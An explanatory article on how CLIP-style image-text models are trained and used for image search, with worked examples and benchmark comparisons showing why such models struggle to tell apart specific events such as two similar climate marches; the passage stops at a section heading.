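# CLIP for image retrieval and its limits in identifying specific events

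## How does CLIP learn to match images with text?

CLIP (Contrastive Language-Image Pre-training) is a neural network that OpenAI released in 2021. It turns a picture or a piece of text into a list of numbers. Both kinds of list lie in the same space, so a program can compute a single score for how closely any picture matches any sentence. CLIP is commonly used to search photo collections. Someone types a description, and the software ranks the photos by score. Other laboratories have since built many models with the same design, and "CLIP-style model" is a convenient name for all of them.

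One photograph shows the climate march through Glasgow in November 2021, during the United Nations climate summit there. Another shows a climate march in London two years earlier. Both have a wet street, a crowd in coats and a row of cardboard signs, and if the lettering is out of focus, few people could tell which is which. The pictures share a scene type, meaning the general kind of situation a picture shows (here, a street protest), but each shows a different specific event, meaning one occurrence with its own place and date. A picture editor who asks for the Glasgow march and gets the London one has the right scene type but the wrong event. A CLIP-style model might make the same mistake, and where its numbers come from helps explain why.

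### Two encoders and one score

A CLIP-style model consists of two networks, an image encoder and a text encoder. In the largest CLIP models, the image encoder is a vision transformer, which cuts the picture into small squares, turns each square into a vector and combines the vectors over many layers. One of these models, ViT-L/14, uses squares 14 pixels wide, so it divides a 224-by-224-pixel picture into 256 squares. The text encoder is also a transformer. It splits a sentence into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and produces one vector for the whole sentence. The last step in each network outputs a vector called an embedding, which has the same length for images and text (768 numbers in ViT-L/14).

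Neither network has access to the other's input, so the Glasgow photograph gets the same embedding whether the query is "climate march" or "Glasgow, 6 November 2021". Engineers call this arrangement a bi-encoder or dual encoder.

The software then normalises each embedding, dividing it by its own length so that it has length 1. For normalised embeddings $x$ (image) and $y$ (text), the similarity score is the sum of the products of their entries, which equals the cosine of the angle between them:

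$$s = x \cdot y = \cos\theta$$

In two dimensions, the dot product of $(0.6, 0.8)$ and $(0.8, 0.6)$ is $0.48 + 0.48 = 0.96$, while the dot product of two vectors at right angles is 0. This similarity score is not the probability that a caption is true.

### The contrastive loss

At the start of training the weights of both networks are random and the scores mean nothing. Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, gave the networks a matching task. Each training step takes a batch of $N$ images with their captions and computes the score of every image with every caption. It then adjusts both encoders so that the $N$ true pairs score higher than the mismatched ones. The quantity that training reduces is the contrastive loss:

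$$L = -\frac{1}{2N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left[\log\frac{e^{s_{ii}/\tau}}{\sum_{j} e^{s_{ij}/\tau}} + \log\frac{e^{s_{ii}/\tau}}{\sum_{j} e^{s_{ji}/\tau}}\right]$$

Here $s_{ij}$ is the score of image $i$ with caption $j$. The loss is called symmetric because the first fraction measures how well the model picks the right caption for image $i$, and the second measures how well it picks the right image for caption $i$. The temperature $\tau$ sets how much a small difference in score counts. Radford and colleagues started $\tau$ at 0.07 and trained it along with the other weights, capping the multiplier $1/\tau$ at 100.

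Suppose a batch holds three pairs, with these invented scores:

| | "climate march, Glasgow" | "climate march, London" | "dog on a beach" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Glasgow photo | 0.30 | 0.28 | 0.10 |
| London photo | 0.27 | 0.31 | 0.12 |
| Dog photo | 0.08 | 0.11 | 0.29 |

With the multiplier at 100, the Glasgow row becomes 30, 28 and 10. The true caption's share is $e^{30}/(e^{30}+e^{28}+e^{10})$, or about 0.88, and its loss is $-\ln 0.88 \approx 0.127$. The London row gives a share of 0.98 and a loss of 0.018, and the dog row a loss of practically zero. The average over the rows is 0.048. Reading down the columns gives losses of 0.049, 0.049 and zero, an average of 0.032. The loss for the batch is the mean of the two averages, about 0.04. At the starting temperature of 0.07 the same nine scores give a loss of about 0.40, because a gap of 0.02 then hardly separates the captions. (Temperature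 matters only in training. Multiplying every score by the same positive number leaves a ranking as it was.)

Nearly all the loss in this batch comes from confusing the two marches. The London caption is a hard negative for the Glasgow photo, meaning a wrong caption that closely resembles the right one. Without the London pair, the Glasgow photo's loss falls from 0.127 to about two billionths, because the encoders can easily tell a march from a dog without knowing anything about Glasgow. Training therefore pushes a model to separate two events only when a batch contains both, or something close to both.

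Batch size affects how often that happens. CLIP trained on batches of 32,768 pairs, so it had to match each photograph to its caption among 32,767 wrong ones. If one web picture in 10,000 showed a street march, a batch of that size would hold about three. When two pictures come from the same march, the loss counts the caption of one as wrong for the other, even if it fits both. The loss assumes that one image's text is unrelated to any other image, an assumption that Zhai, Mustafa and colleagues (2023) acknowledge in *Sigmoid Loss for Language Image Pre-Training* is usually noisy and imperfect.

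### What the captions contain

CLIP learned from 400 million image-text pairs collected from the internet. Radford and colleagues chose 500,000 search terms, largely from English Wikipedia, and gathered at most 20,000 pairs for each so that common terms would not dominate. OpenAI published the trained model but not the training data. Projects that described their data more openly give the best view of what such collections look like.

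Much of this text is alt-text, which a web page displays if an image fails to load and which screen readers read aloud to blind users. *Scaling Up Visual and Vision-Language Representation Learning With Noisy Text Supervision* (Jia, Yang and colleagues, 2021) shows a few random examples from the 1.8 billion pairs used to train ALIGN, Google's counterpart to CLIP. "Motorcycle front wheel" describes its picture. "File london barge race 2 jpg" includes a city and a kind of event, and "file frankfurt airport skyline 2017 05 jpg" includes a place and what looks like a month. Another begins "thumbnail for version as of 21" and describes nothing in the image.

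The Frankfurt caption is the most relevant to event search because it gives both a place and a date. A network trained on enough pictures of Frankfurt's skyline can use it to identify the airport, but the skyline can hardly show that the date is May 2017. During training, the date is just more text paired with the matching image, and the encoders can use it only to the extent that something visible tends to occur with it.

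Filtering changes which kinds of captions remain in the training data. Jia and colleagues dropped any alt-text shared by more than ten images, along with texts of fewer than three words or more than twenty, and texts containing very rare words. The last rule probably removed some obscure place names. Schuhmann, Beaumont and colleagues (2022), in *LAION-5B*, started from some 50 billion images in a public web archive and used CLIP itself as the filter. They discarded every English pair with a similarity score below 0.28 and every other pair below 0.26. This removed about 90 per cent of the material and left 5.85 billion pairs. This filter favours captions that CLIP already matches to their pictures, so a caption containing only a date and a file number was presumably unlikely to pass.

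### From CLIP to its 2026 successors

CLIP and ALIGN appeared in early 2021 with the same basic design and differed mainly in their training data. ALIGN used a far larger set of images with lightly filtered alt-text, collected without a list of search terms like CLIP's, and Jia and colleagues found that the scale made up for the noise.

Schuhmann and colleagues then did this work in public, training models on 400 million of the LAION pairs with OpenCLIP, a free software package. Their results matched or came close to OpenAI's. *Reproducible scaling laws for contrastive language-image learning* (2022) extended the training to two billion pairs. It also found that OpenAI's models and the OpenCLIP models improved with size in different ways, despite identical architectures and similar training recipes, and traced the difference to the training data.

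SigLIP, the model that Zhai and colleagues introduced in 2023, changed the loss. In place of a multiple-choice question across the whole batch, it puts a separate yes-or-no question for every image and caption:

$$L = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N}\log\sigma\big(z_{ij}(t\,s_{ij}+b)\big), \qquad \sigma(u)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-u}}$$

The label $z_{ij}$ is $+1$ for a true pair and $-1$ for a mismatch, and training adjusts both $t$ and $b$, which start at 10 and $-10$. A score of 0.28 then gives $\sigma(-7.2)$, a match probability of less than one in a thousand, which is a sensible starting guess because almost every pairing in a batch is wrong. The new loss needs less memory than the old one and did clearly better in batches below about 16,000. Zhai and colleagues trained with up to a million pairs per batch and were surprised to find that the benefit levelled off at around 32,000. Larger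 batches would contain more look-alike marches, but the extra competition improved results very little on the general benchmarks they used.

*SigLIP 2* (Tschannen, Gritsenko and colleagues, 2025) kept the sigmoid loss and added other training tasks. A decoder used only during training learns to write captions and locate the objects they mention. Late in training, the image encoder also learns to predict the features of a whole image from part of it, and the features of hidden squares within an image. The training pairs cover 109 languages, but 90 per cent of the pairs come from English pages.

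Meta FAIR's *Meta CLIP 2* (2025) mainly changed how training pairs are chosen and kept the architecture almost the same. The method keeps an image-caption pair only if the caption mentions a concept from a list drawn from Wikipedia and WordNet, a lexical database. It then limits the number of pairs for the most common concepts. Without that limit, "cat" appears millions of times and "Taipei 101", a skyscraper, hardly at all. Meta's researchers extended the procedure to 329 languages, setting the limit in each so that rare concepts supply 6 per cent of the pairs. Of the changes in this line of models, this one is aimed most directly at particular named things.

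The strongest successor from 2026 on standard retrieval tests is TIPSv2, a Google DeepMind model. In *TIPSv2*, Cao, Chen and colleagues (2026) combined a CLIP-type loss with training on individual squares of the image, so that the model's representation of each region better matches the words for what is there. They also mixed web alt-text with captions written by other AI models. In one example, the alt-text for a photo of a panda includes the word "china", but neither machine-written caption does. The shorter caption mentions the animal, the branch and the tree, and the longer one adds that the panda is napping with its legs dangling, amid greenery. Training on long, detailed captions alone worked less well than alternating them with short ones. Cao and colleagues attribute this to the contrastive loss, because picking the right caption out of the batch becomes too easy when every caption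 has so much detail, and the encoders learn less from it.

### Scoring a ranked list

To compare models, researchers run many queries and look at where the correct images land. Suppose a collection holds exactly three photographs of the Glasgow march, and a search for it returns this list:

| Rank | Photograph | Correct? |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Climate march, London | no |
| 2 | Glasgow march, November 2021 | yes |
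| 3 | Glasgow march, November 2021 | yes |
| 4 | Trade-union march, Glasgow | no |
| 5 | Climate march, Berlin | no |
| 6 | Glasgow march, November 2021 | yes |

Recall@K, or R@K, is usually the share of queries with at least one correct item in the top $K$ results. *When AUC Meets Generative Reconstruction* (2026) defines R@5 this way for captions retrieved from an image. This query fails at R@1 and succeeds at R@5. Some studies instead count the share of all relevant items found in the top $K$, which gives this query 2/3 at $K=5$. The two measures agree when each query has a single correct image, but they can differ widely for events, since a news archive may hold hundreds of pictures of one march.

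Mean average precision, or mAP, takes the order into account. Each correct item gets a score equal to the fraction of the list up to that point that is correct, here 1/2 at rank 2, 2/3 at rank 3 and 3/6 at rank 6. These scores average about 0.56, and mAP is the mean of such averages over all queries, ranging from 0 to 1. All these figures depend on what the test's makers accept as correct. If the query had been "street protest", all six photographs would count and the same list would score 1.

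COCO, a standard benchmark, pairs everyday photographs with captions written by human annotators. Cao and colleagues compared models on it zero-shot, meaning with no training on the benchmark. Given a caption, CLIP ranked the right photograph first 36.5 per cent of the time, OpenCLIP 51.4, SigLIP 2 56.1, a Meta model from *Perception Encoder* (2025) 58.1, and TIPSv2 60.7. Tschannen and colleagues list a higher figure, 63.1, for a model called DFN, but the network that filtered DFN's training data had been trained on COCO. Models that learn by writing captions, with no contrastive loss, still do worse at this task. In *Let ViT Speak* (2026), the best of them ranked the right photograph first 76.2 per cent of the time on Flickr30K, a similar benchmark, compared with 85.3 for SigLIP 2.

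The rise from 36.5 to 60.7 is large for five years' work on the same design. It shows that models have become better at finding a photograph from a description of what is visible in it, but such a description of the Glasgow march would fit the London march about as well.

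## How is a CLIP model used to search a collection of images?

A search program runs every picture through CLIP's image encoder once, in advance, and stores the embeddings in an index that links each one to its picture. When someone types a query, only the text encoder has to run. The program takes the dot product of the query's embedding with each stored one, sorts the pictures by this score and shows the highest-scoring ones. If the rows of a matrix $X$ are the normalised image embeddings and $q$ is the normalised query embedding, the single matrix product $s = Xq$ gives the scores for all the pictures.

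### Storage and nearest-neighbour search

The smaller CLIP models, such as ViT-B/32, produce 512 numbers per picture. At 4 bytes each, a million pictures take up about 2 GB, which fits in a laptop's memory. (ViT-L/14, with 768 numbers, needs about 3 GB.) A graphics processor that embeds 1,000 pictures a second would build the index in about 17 minutes. Comparing a query with all million pictures takes 512 million multiplications and about as many additions, which an ordinary processor finishes in a fraction of a second. A new picture just adds a row to the index, but switching models requires embedding the whole collection again, because embeddings from two separately trained models are not comparable.

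Comparing the query with every image vector is slow when the collection holds billions of pictures. Approximate nearest-neighbour search is faster because it looks at only a small part of the collection, but it will miss some of the best matches. One method groups the vectors into clusters and stores the centre of each. If it splits a million vectors into 1,000 clusters of equal size, the program compares the query with the 1,000 centres and then with the vectors in the ten nearest clusters, which takes about 11,000 comparisons. It misses any matching photograph in the other 990 clusters.

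Another common method, HNSW (hierarchical navigable small world), links each vector to a few dozen near neighbours. The search starts at one vector, moves to the linked vector closest to the query, and repeats until no link leads any closer. Sparser upper layers with longer links let the first moves cross the collection quickly. Many systems also shrink the vectors by quantization, for instance by storing each number in one byte instead of four. Our million pictures then need 0.5 GB, but the scores become slightly less exact. This matters most when scores nearly tie, as they may for pictures of two similar marches.

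### Searching with pictures and searching video

The same index can also be searched with a picture. In image-to-image search, the program compares the picture's embedding with the others and returns similar images. When OpenAI used this method to look for duplicates in its data, some true copies with fine textures like fur scored surprisingly low after resizing. Different objects that people would describe in the same words, such as two footballs or two flowers of one species, scored as almost identical. An editor who submits a photograph of the Glasgow march is therefore likely to get pictures of other marches among the results. In image-to-text search, the index holds embeddings of captions instead, and the program finds the captions closest to a picture.

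Most CLIP-style models accept only still pictures, so video search usually works on sampled frames. Software can take a frame every few seconds or choose keyframes, each of which represents a shot. *Beyond Metadata* (2025) describes such a system at NHK Archives, part of Japan's public broadcaster, which runs a Japanese-language CLIP model on its own machines to keep sensitive footage out of the cloud. To get one embedding for a whole video, software often averages the embeddings of its frames. *Clipstral* (2026) introduces a model from the French company Mistral AI that processes 16 frames together, so that its embedding can reflect movement between them. In a two-minute video, those frames are more than seven seconds apart, and anything that happens between them is lost.

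### Why a good match scores only about 0.3

The GDELT Project, which monitors news media around the world, used CLIP to search a Russian news programme for "nuclear". In the results printed in its *Natural Language Visual Search Of Television News Using OpenAI's CLIP* (2022), the best frame scored 0.284 and the fourteenth 0.256. A cosine of 0.3 corresponds to an angle of about 73 degrees, but a good match can score this low because the contrastive loss depends only on differences between scores. With the multiplier at 100, a caption that leads another by 0.05 gets about 150 times as much weight, whether the two scores are 0.30 and 0.25 or 0.90 and 0.85.

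Image and text embeddings also occupy separate regions of the space, and researchers call the distance between them the modality gap. Suppose a picture and its caption agreed perfectly except for a fixed gap vector $g$ between the two regions. For normalised embeddings, $|x-y|^2 = 2-2s$, so their score would be

$$s = 1 - \tfrac{1}{2}|g|^2.$$

A gap of length 1 between image and text embeddings would limit even a perfect match to a cosine similarity of 0.5. Real pairs score even lower, presumably in part because a caption mentions only some of what a picture shows.

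Chowers, Barzelay and colleagues (2026), in *Is the Modality Gap a Bug or a Feature?*, trace the gap to the start of training, when the untrained networks place all images in one tight cluster and all texts in another. They prove that, under certain conditions, training first flattens each cluster along the line between the two, then aligns matching images and texts in every other direction. Along that line, the pull towards matches and the push away from mismatches cancel out, so the gap remains. The cause is still disputed, and *On the modality gap and the contrastive loss in multi-modal representation learning* (2026) cites experiments that found neither the starting position nor differences in the data responsible.

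Closing the gap between image and text embeddings does little for search. Adding the same vector $v$ to every image embedding changes all of a query's scores by the same amount, $q \cdot v$, so their order stays the same unless the program normalises the vectors again. When Chowers and colleagues moved one kind of embedding towards the other in real models, accuracy did not fall and the results became less sensitive to small disturbances such as quantization. *When Modality Gap Reduction Fails* (2026) cites several studies in which a smaller gap brought no consistent improvement. The gap also persists in better models. *Cross-Modal Redundancy and the Geometry of Vision-Language Embeddings* (2026) reports a gap of 0.72 for CLIP and 1.08 for SigLIP 2. The gap does matter when an index mixes pictures with written captions. A text query may score higher with loosely related captions than with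 the right picture, so it is safer to rank pictures and captions separately.

Software can turn the scores into percentages with the formula from the contrastive loss, but these percentages depend on which candidates are in the list, so they aren't true probabilities. In the invented example from the previous section, the Glasgow caption got 88 per cent for the Glasgow photo. Without that caption, the London caption gets almost 100 per cent. A search program likewise returns its top ten whether or not the collection contains anything relevant, and a cut-off score that works for one query or model can fail for another.

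### Pictures that match too many queries

Some images, called hubs, rank high for many unrelated queries. Hubs are common in spaces with many dimensions, where a vector near the middle of the collection is fairly close to everything. *Cross Modal Retrieval with Querybank Normalisation* (2021) tested several methods on MSR-VTT, a video-search benchmark, and found that each returned a few videos extremely often and others never. *NeighborRetr* (2025) counted how often each image appeared among the 15 nearest to a text query and found a similar pattern in CLIP. It separates good hubs from bad ones, since an image can legitimately fit many captions. In a news archive, a generic photograph of a crowd with placards might become a hub for protest queries.

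One correction divides an image's score by a measure of how well that image matches all the other queries:

$$s'(q,c) = s(q,c)\,\frac{e^{s(q,c)}}{\sum_{q'} e^{s(q',c)}}$$

Here $c$ is a candidate image and the sum runs over every query in the test. *Clipstral* reports that this changed average R@1 by no more than two points for any model tested and did not change the models' ranking. A live search engine doesn't have all its queries in advance, so it would need a stored sample of typical ones.

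### Wording and length of the query

CLIP's text encoder was trained mostly on sentences, and a single word can be ambiguous ("crane" can mean a bird or a machine). OpenAI found that putting "a photo of" before each caption raised R@1 by one to two points on two standard benchmarks. Another common remedy is to embed several wordings and average the embeddings.

Small changes in wording can also reshuffle a ranking. In *On the Brittleness of CLIP Text Encoders*, Tran and Rossetto (2025) ran 190 queries over about a million keyframes, using seven CLIP-style models, and then altered the queries slightly. Adding a full stop at the end changed some results. Using synonyms, rephrasing the query or cutting it down to keywords changed them far more. When queries were cut to keywords, removing the other words had more effect than shuffling the keywords. On a scale where 0 means identical rankings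 and 1 means no overlap, the baseline difference was 0.57. The scale measures how much two rankings agree, not which is better. Two wordings could return different frames and both be right if a collection has hundreds of suitable ones, but if only three photographs show the Glasgow march, a reshuffled ranking can easily push them out of the top results.

CLIP's text encoder can take at most 77 tokens, including a start and an end marker, because it learned only 77 position vectors. Software normally cuts off anything longer. Two captions that differ only after the cut therefore get the same embedding, and a press caption that ends with the place and date may lose both. Long-CLIP, a 2024 variant, stretches the position vectors to fit more text. Clipstral's text encoder has no fixed limit, and the one in Google's EmbeddingGemma 2 accepts 8,192 tokens.

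The effect shows up on DOCCI, a benchmark whose captions are typically about 600 characters long. Meta CLIP 2 still has the 77-token limit and truncated more than 95 per cent of them. *Clipstral* reports an average R@1 across text-to-image and image-to-text search of 81 for the larger version of Meta CLIP 2, 93 for Clipstral and 95 for EmbeddingGemma 2. The models also differ in other ways, so the limit may not explain the whole gap. The limit does not affect queries of a few words.

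### Accuracy on standard benchmarks

The table gives zero-shot R@1 on COCO and Flickr30K, in per cent. The CLIP figures are OpenAI's own, and the rest come from *Clipstral*, which tested each model at four picture sizes and kept the best result.

| Model | COCO, text to image | COCO, image to text | Flickr30K, text to image | Flickr30K, image to text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP (2021) | 37.8 | 58.4 | 68.7 | 88.0 |
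| Meta CLIP 2 | 50.8 | 68.2 | 79.6 | 93.4 |
| SigLIP 2 | 56.1 | 71.6 | 83.8 | 94.6 |
| Perception Encoder | 57.3 | 74.1 | 87.0 | 96.9 |
| TIPSv2 | 59.9 | 74.0 | 84.8 | 95.5 |
| Clipstral | 55.5 | 75.0 | 84.1 | 95.7 |
| EmbeddingGemma 2 | 57.3 | 70.6 | 85.3 | 95.1 |
| Qwen3-VL-Embedding (8B) | 61.1 | 80.4 | 87.9 | 97.3 |

Some figures differ by about a point from those in the previous section because the test settings differ. Image-to-text search looks easier partly because each picture has five correct captions and any of them counts. COCO scores are lower than Flickr30K scores partly because the COCO test has 5,000 pictures and the Flickr30K test has only 1,000. An archive of a million pictures would contain far more wrong pictures that could rank above the right one.

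The last two models in the table are adapted multimodal language models, which take both images and text as input. Contrastive training turns such a model into an embedder that uses a single network for both. It still embeds queries and images separately, so the index works as before. Alibaba's Qwen3-VL-Embedding also accepts an instruction with the query, such as "Retrieve an image of this news caption." Task-specific instructions raised the average retrieval score of its 2-billion-parameter version from 74.4 to 77.5. The 8-billion-parameter version scores highest in every column, but it is more than six times the size of Clipstral.

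The captions in COCO and Flickr30K describe what an annotator could see in the picture. *C-CLIP* (Theisen, 2024) contrasts two texts for the same photograph, one saying that an elephant is standing next to a tree in a field and the other a headline about Kenya's first wildlife census. Theisen calls the first kind descriptive and the second commentative, and argues that CLIP models learn from descriptive text. This is a fair account of the benchmarks but too sweeping as a claim about training, because web alt-text also contains place names and dates.

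A good score on them is therefore weak evidence about news pictures. On VisualNews, whose captions mostly name people, places and events, TIPSv2 found the right photograph among 1,000 only 53 per cent of the time, compared with 87 for Meta CLIP 2, which does worse on COCO. (A later section takes up benchmarks built around particular events.)

CLIP models are also weak on small details. *Clipstral* tests models on 191 large photographs where the right caption differs from the wrong ones only in a detail that takes up a small part of the picture. Guessing would score 36 per cent, no model scored above 46 per cent, and people scored about 99 per cent. When the researchers cropped the pictures to the relevant area, Clipstral reached 67.5 per cent. A street sign at the edge of a crowd scene might identify the city but have almost no effect on the picture's embedding.

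### GDELT's search of television news

GDELT's Visual Explorer holds one frame for every four seconds of 1.5 million broadcasts on 98 channels, according to GDELT Project's *Visual Explorer*. For the "nuclear" search, GDELT ran rclip, a free program that applies CLIP to a folder of pictures, on the frames from a single episode of the Russian talk show *60 Minutes*. Each frame's number shows its position in the video, so the top result, number 737, comes from about 49 minutes into the programme.

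Most of the top 100 frames for "nuclear" showed the radiation warning symbol or what looked like nuclear explosions. "Drone" returned drones, their controllers and footage filmed from the air, along with some false positives. "China" returned the flag and the country's leader, but also frames with the word on screen. A search for the American presenter Tucker Carlson seemed to work largely through captions showing his name, although frames with his face ranked higher. The GDELT Project didn't count the relevant frames that the search missed, so recall can't be calculated from this trial. None of the queries named a particular event, and the channel and date were already in the file names.

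Searching the whole archive is a much larger task. GDELT Project's *AI In Production* estimates the cost for 3 billion frames, each represented by an embedding of 1,408 numbers. Commercial services would charge $180,000 to $300,000 to create the embeddings. An HNSW index of them would need about 17 TB of memory, or a quarter of that with quantization, though GDELT was unsure how much precision quantization would lose. Live search would cost from about $80,000 a month to more than $9 million. The highest estimate is for a service that charges to rebuild the index each time enough new frames arrive. If the provider retires the embedding model, the whole archive has to be embedded again.

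GDELT has since tried an approach that doesn't use embeddings. In *Using Gemini To Visually Describe An Entire Broadcast For Keyword-Based Visual Search*, GDELT used Google's multimodal language model Gemini to describe each 24-second row in a grid of small stills from an Afghan broadcast. Researchers can then search the descriptions by keyword. Describing the half-hour programme cost $0.017. At that rate, describing all 3 billion frames would cost about $113,000, less than embedding them at the earlier prices. The descriptions include names such as Kabul and the programme's title. GDELT calls them extremely accurate, but the post covers only one broadcast and gives no count of errors.

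### U-CESE at the AI Challenge HCMC

The AI Challenge HCMC is a video-search competition in Ho Chi Minh City. In 2025 it gave teams 1,478 videos from Vietnamese television programmes, totalling 324 hours. In one task, teams had five minutes to find a particular moment from written hints that arrived a minute apart. In another, they saw a 20-second extract and had to locate it. In a third, they also had to answer a question about the moment. In a fourth, they had to find several key frames of one action in order, such as when oil, beef, onion and sesbania flower each first touched a frying pan.

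*U-CESE* (Le, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) describes one team's Unified Clip-based Event Search Engine, where "clip" means a piece of video. The engine first selects keyframes by saving each frame as a JPEG and comparing file sizes, which stay similar in a still scene and jump at a cut or during rapid movement. It keeps the 2 per cent of frames with the sharpest changes, and at least one frame every two seconds. If the videos run at 25 frames a second, this gives roughly 0.6 to 1.2 million keyframes, about as many as in the 2 GB example above. In a test on one video, the method selected a keyframe within half a second of every shot change that a trained detector had marked.

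MobileCLIP, a small CLIP-style model, embeds the keyframes, and the Milvus database stores the vectors. A speech recogniser transcribes the sound. Gemini then writes a caption for each shot, using the transcript and a running memory of earlier shots, so a caption can identify a man as the contestant introduced several minutes earlier. The engine indexes these texts both as embeddings and as ordinary words.

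A user can enter several queries at once and choose whether each one searches frames or text. The engine collects the matching moments, groups them by video and forms clips up to a maximum length. It ranks clips by how many different queries they match and uses the highest single score only to break ties. For the Glasgow march, someone could search the frames for a crowd with placards and the soundtrack transcripts for "Glasgow". A clip that matched both queries would rank above a London clip that matched only the first, even if the London crowd scored higher.

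Le and colleagues report excellent results in the final round, especially on the question and key-frame tasks, but give no scores. They also don't test the engine without its captions or transcripts, so it is unclear how much MobileCLIP contributed to its success.

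## What does the similarity score measure?

If CLIP were trained to the optimum of its contrastive loss, the similarity score would be the logarithm of how much more often an image and a text occur together than they would by chance, up to a scale factor and a constant. Part of that logarithm reflects the type of scene and part reflects the specific event, and the event part can be zero even when the caption is correct.

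### The ideal score

Take one image $x$ from a training batch and the batch's $N$ captions. One caption came with $x$, and the rest came with unrelated images, so they are random samples of web captions. Let $p(y)$ be the overall probability of caption $y$, and $p(y \mid x)$ its probability given the image. A caption that is 500 times as likely with this image as it is overall is a strong candidate for the true one. By Bayes' rule, the probability that caption $i$ came with $x$ is

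$$P(i)=\frac{r(x,y_i)}{\sum_{j} r(x,y_j)},\qquad r(x,y)=\frac{p(y\mid x)}{p(y)}$$

The contrastive loss contains a fraction of the same form, with $e^{s/\tau}$ in place of $r$. The average loss is lowest when the two fractions are equal, so $e^{s/\tau}$ must be proportional to $r$. Taking logarithms gives $s/\tau = \ln r(x,y) + a(x)$, where $a(x)$ can be any function of the image because it cancels out of the fraction.

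The other half of the loss picks the right image for a caption. The same reasoning gives $s/\tau = \ln[p(x \mid y)/p(x)] + b(y)$. Both ratios equal $p(x,y)/(p(x)\,p(y))$, so $a(x)$ has to equal $b(y)$ for every image and every caption, which is possible only if both are the same constant $c$:

$$\frac{s(x,y)}{\tau}=\ln\frac{p(x,y)}{p(x)\,p(y)}+c$$

The logarithm on the right is called pointwise mutual information. It is zero when an image and a text occur together as often as chance predicts, and negative when they occur together less often. *Weighted Point Set Embedding for Multimodal Contrastive Learning Toward Optimal Similarity Metric* (Uesaka, Suzuki et al., 2024) restates this known result for CLIP's loss, and *CLIP-like Model as a Foundational Density Ratio Estimator* (Uchiyama, Yanagi et al., 2025) extends it to SigLIP. SigLIP's yes-or-no loss also fixes the constant at minus the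 logarithm of the number of wrong captions per image. For a batch of 32,768, that is about $-10.4$, close to the starting value of $-10$.

CLIP multiplies cosine similarity by 100, so a difference of 0.01 in cosine similarity corresponds to a difference of 1 in the logarithm of the ratio. In GDELT's search for "nuclear", the top frame's cosine similarity was 0.028 higher than the fourteenth's. If the scores were ideal, the top frame's ratio would be about 16 times the fourteenth's.

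Real models only approximate this. Uchiyama and colleagues include a normalising factor that depends on the image when the model compares captions, and on the text when it compares images. The factor doesn't change the ranking for a single query, but it can differ between queries, which helps explain why one cut-off score doesn't work for every query.

The probabilities also describe the training data, whether or not the captions are true. If many websites illustrated reports of the Glasgow march with a photograph from London, the ideal score for that wrong pairing would be high.

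### The scene term and the event term

A caption such as "climate march, Glasgow, November 2021" states a scene type and a specific event. Ignoring the exact wording, the chain rule of probability splits the ideal score into two parts:

$$\ln\frac{p(\text{scene},\text{event}\mid x)}{p(\text{scene},\text{event})}=\ln\frac{p(\text{scene}\mid x)}{p(\text{scene})}+\ln\frac{p(\text{event}\mid x,\text{scene})}{p(\text{event}\mid \text{scene})}$$

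Suppose one caption in 1,000 concerns a protest, and a photograph unmistakably shows one. The scene term is then $\ln 1{,}000$, or about 6.9. Suppose also that the training data covers 500 protests, with equally many pictures of each. Knowing only that the scene is a protest, the probability of any particular event is 1/500. The event term depends on how far the picture narrows this down:

| What the picture shows | Protests that fit | Event term | Effect on cosine |
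|---|---|---|---|
| A crowd with blurred placards | 500 | $\ln 1 = 0$ | 0 |
| A landmark | 5 | $\ln 100 \approx 4.6$ | 0.046 |
| A banner with a legible place and date | 1 | $\ln 500 \approx 6.2$ | 0.062 |

The Glasgow caption, the London caption and the plain caption "street protest" all score 6.9 for the blurred crowd. Even a perfect model with unlimited training data would score them equally. The ideal score doesn't penalise a detail that the picture neither supports nor contradicts, so a high score for a caption that names an event isn't evidence that the picture supports the name.

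The landmark adds 4.6 to the score of every protest that fits it. If the picture shows a recognisable Glasgow square, the 2021 climate march may still tie with four other demonstrations held there, while protests in other cities score far lower. This also requires the model to have learned which captions go with that square.

The possible gain is smaller for an event that accounts for a large share of the data. If half of all protest pictures came from one march, even a legible banner would add only $\ln 2$, or about 0.7, to the score of that march's caption.

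### What random negatives can teach

In principle, training on random batches requires some knowledge of events, even though a random wrong caption usually concerns a different kind of scene. The derivation above used only random wrong captions, and the ideal score still contains the event term. This holds for any batch of two or more pairs, but batch size affects how much the loss falls when a model learns to tell events apart.

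If one caption in 1,000 concerns a protest, a batch of 32,768 holds about 33 of them. A model that recognises only the scene type can do no better than give these captions equal probability, so its loss is about 3.5 for each protest picture. If recognising a landmark rules out 99 per cent of the other protests, the average loss falls to about 0.2. Training on batches of this size therefore pushes the model to learn the landmark.

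In a batch of 128, a protest picture has only a 12 per cent chance of appearing with a second protest caption. The scene-only model's loss averages about 0.09, so knowing the event can lower it by only about a fortieth as much as in the large batch. Small batches are common in fine-tuning, where researchers often add hard negatives.

The calculation for the large batch overstates the incentive to learn about events, since many protest captions name no event and others can be told apart by visible details such as a red banner or umbrellas. Protests also make up only a thousandth of the data in this example, so eliminating the loss on them would reduce the overall loss by about 0.0035. Any two particular events also rarely appear in the same batch. With 500 equally common protests, a batch containing the Glasgow photo would include a caption from the London march only about one time in 16.

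When a CLIP-style model confuses two events, the difference may not be visible in the picture, training may rarely have required the model to learn it, or the encoder may have lost it in reducing the input to one fixed-length vector. If the difference is not visible, it has to come from a caption or another record. Better training might help if the model has not learned it, and longer vectors or several vectors per picture might help if the encoder lost it.

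### News captions and facts outside the picture

News photographs give the clearest examples of facts that aren't visible. *CLIPScore* (Hessel, Holtzman and colleagues, 2021) graded software-written captions by multiplying CLIP's similarity score by 2.5. On literal descriptions of everyday photographs, these grades agreed with human ratings better than the established measures did, which compare a new caption with reference captions written by people.

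The CLIPScore paper tests its measure on pictures from the *New York Times*, where 95 per cent of captions contain at least one named entity, such as a person or place. For each of 106 pictures, 20 people chose between two machine-written captions. CLIPScore matched their choices 65 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. METEOR, an older measure that compares a caption's words with those of the published one, matched them 93 per cent of the time.

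The comparison favours METEOR because the judges had to choose the caption closer to the published one. It shows how much METEOR gains from a reference caption, but little about how well either measure works with only the picture. CLIP's 65 per cent still shows that its score contains a little information about news captions.

Hessel and colleagues found that CLIP did well when the picture contained a clue. It chose 1933 over 1977 for a black-and-white photograph, and it confidently recognised Muhammad Ali boxing. Its most common failures involved captions that nobody could have checked from the picture. For a photograph of a room, CLIP gave the higher score to "The dining room at Elle Decor", while the judges preferred a caption that mentioned the Junior League of New York. The published caption explained that the home was part of a tour run by the League. Nothing in the room shows this,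 so the event term is close to zero.

### Word order

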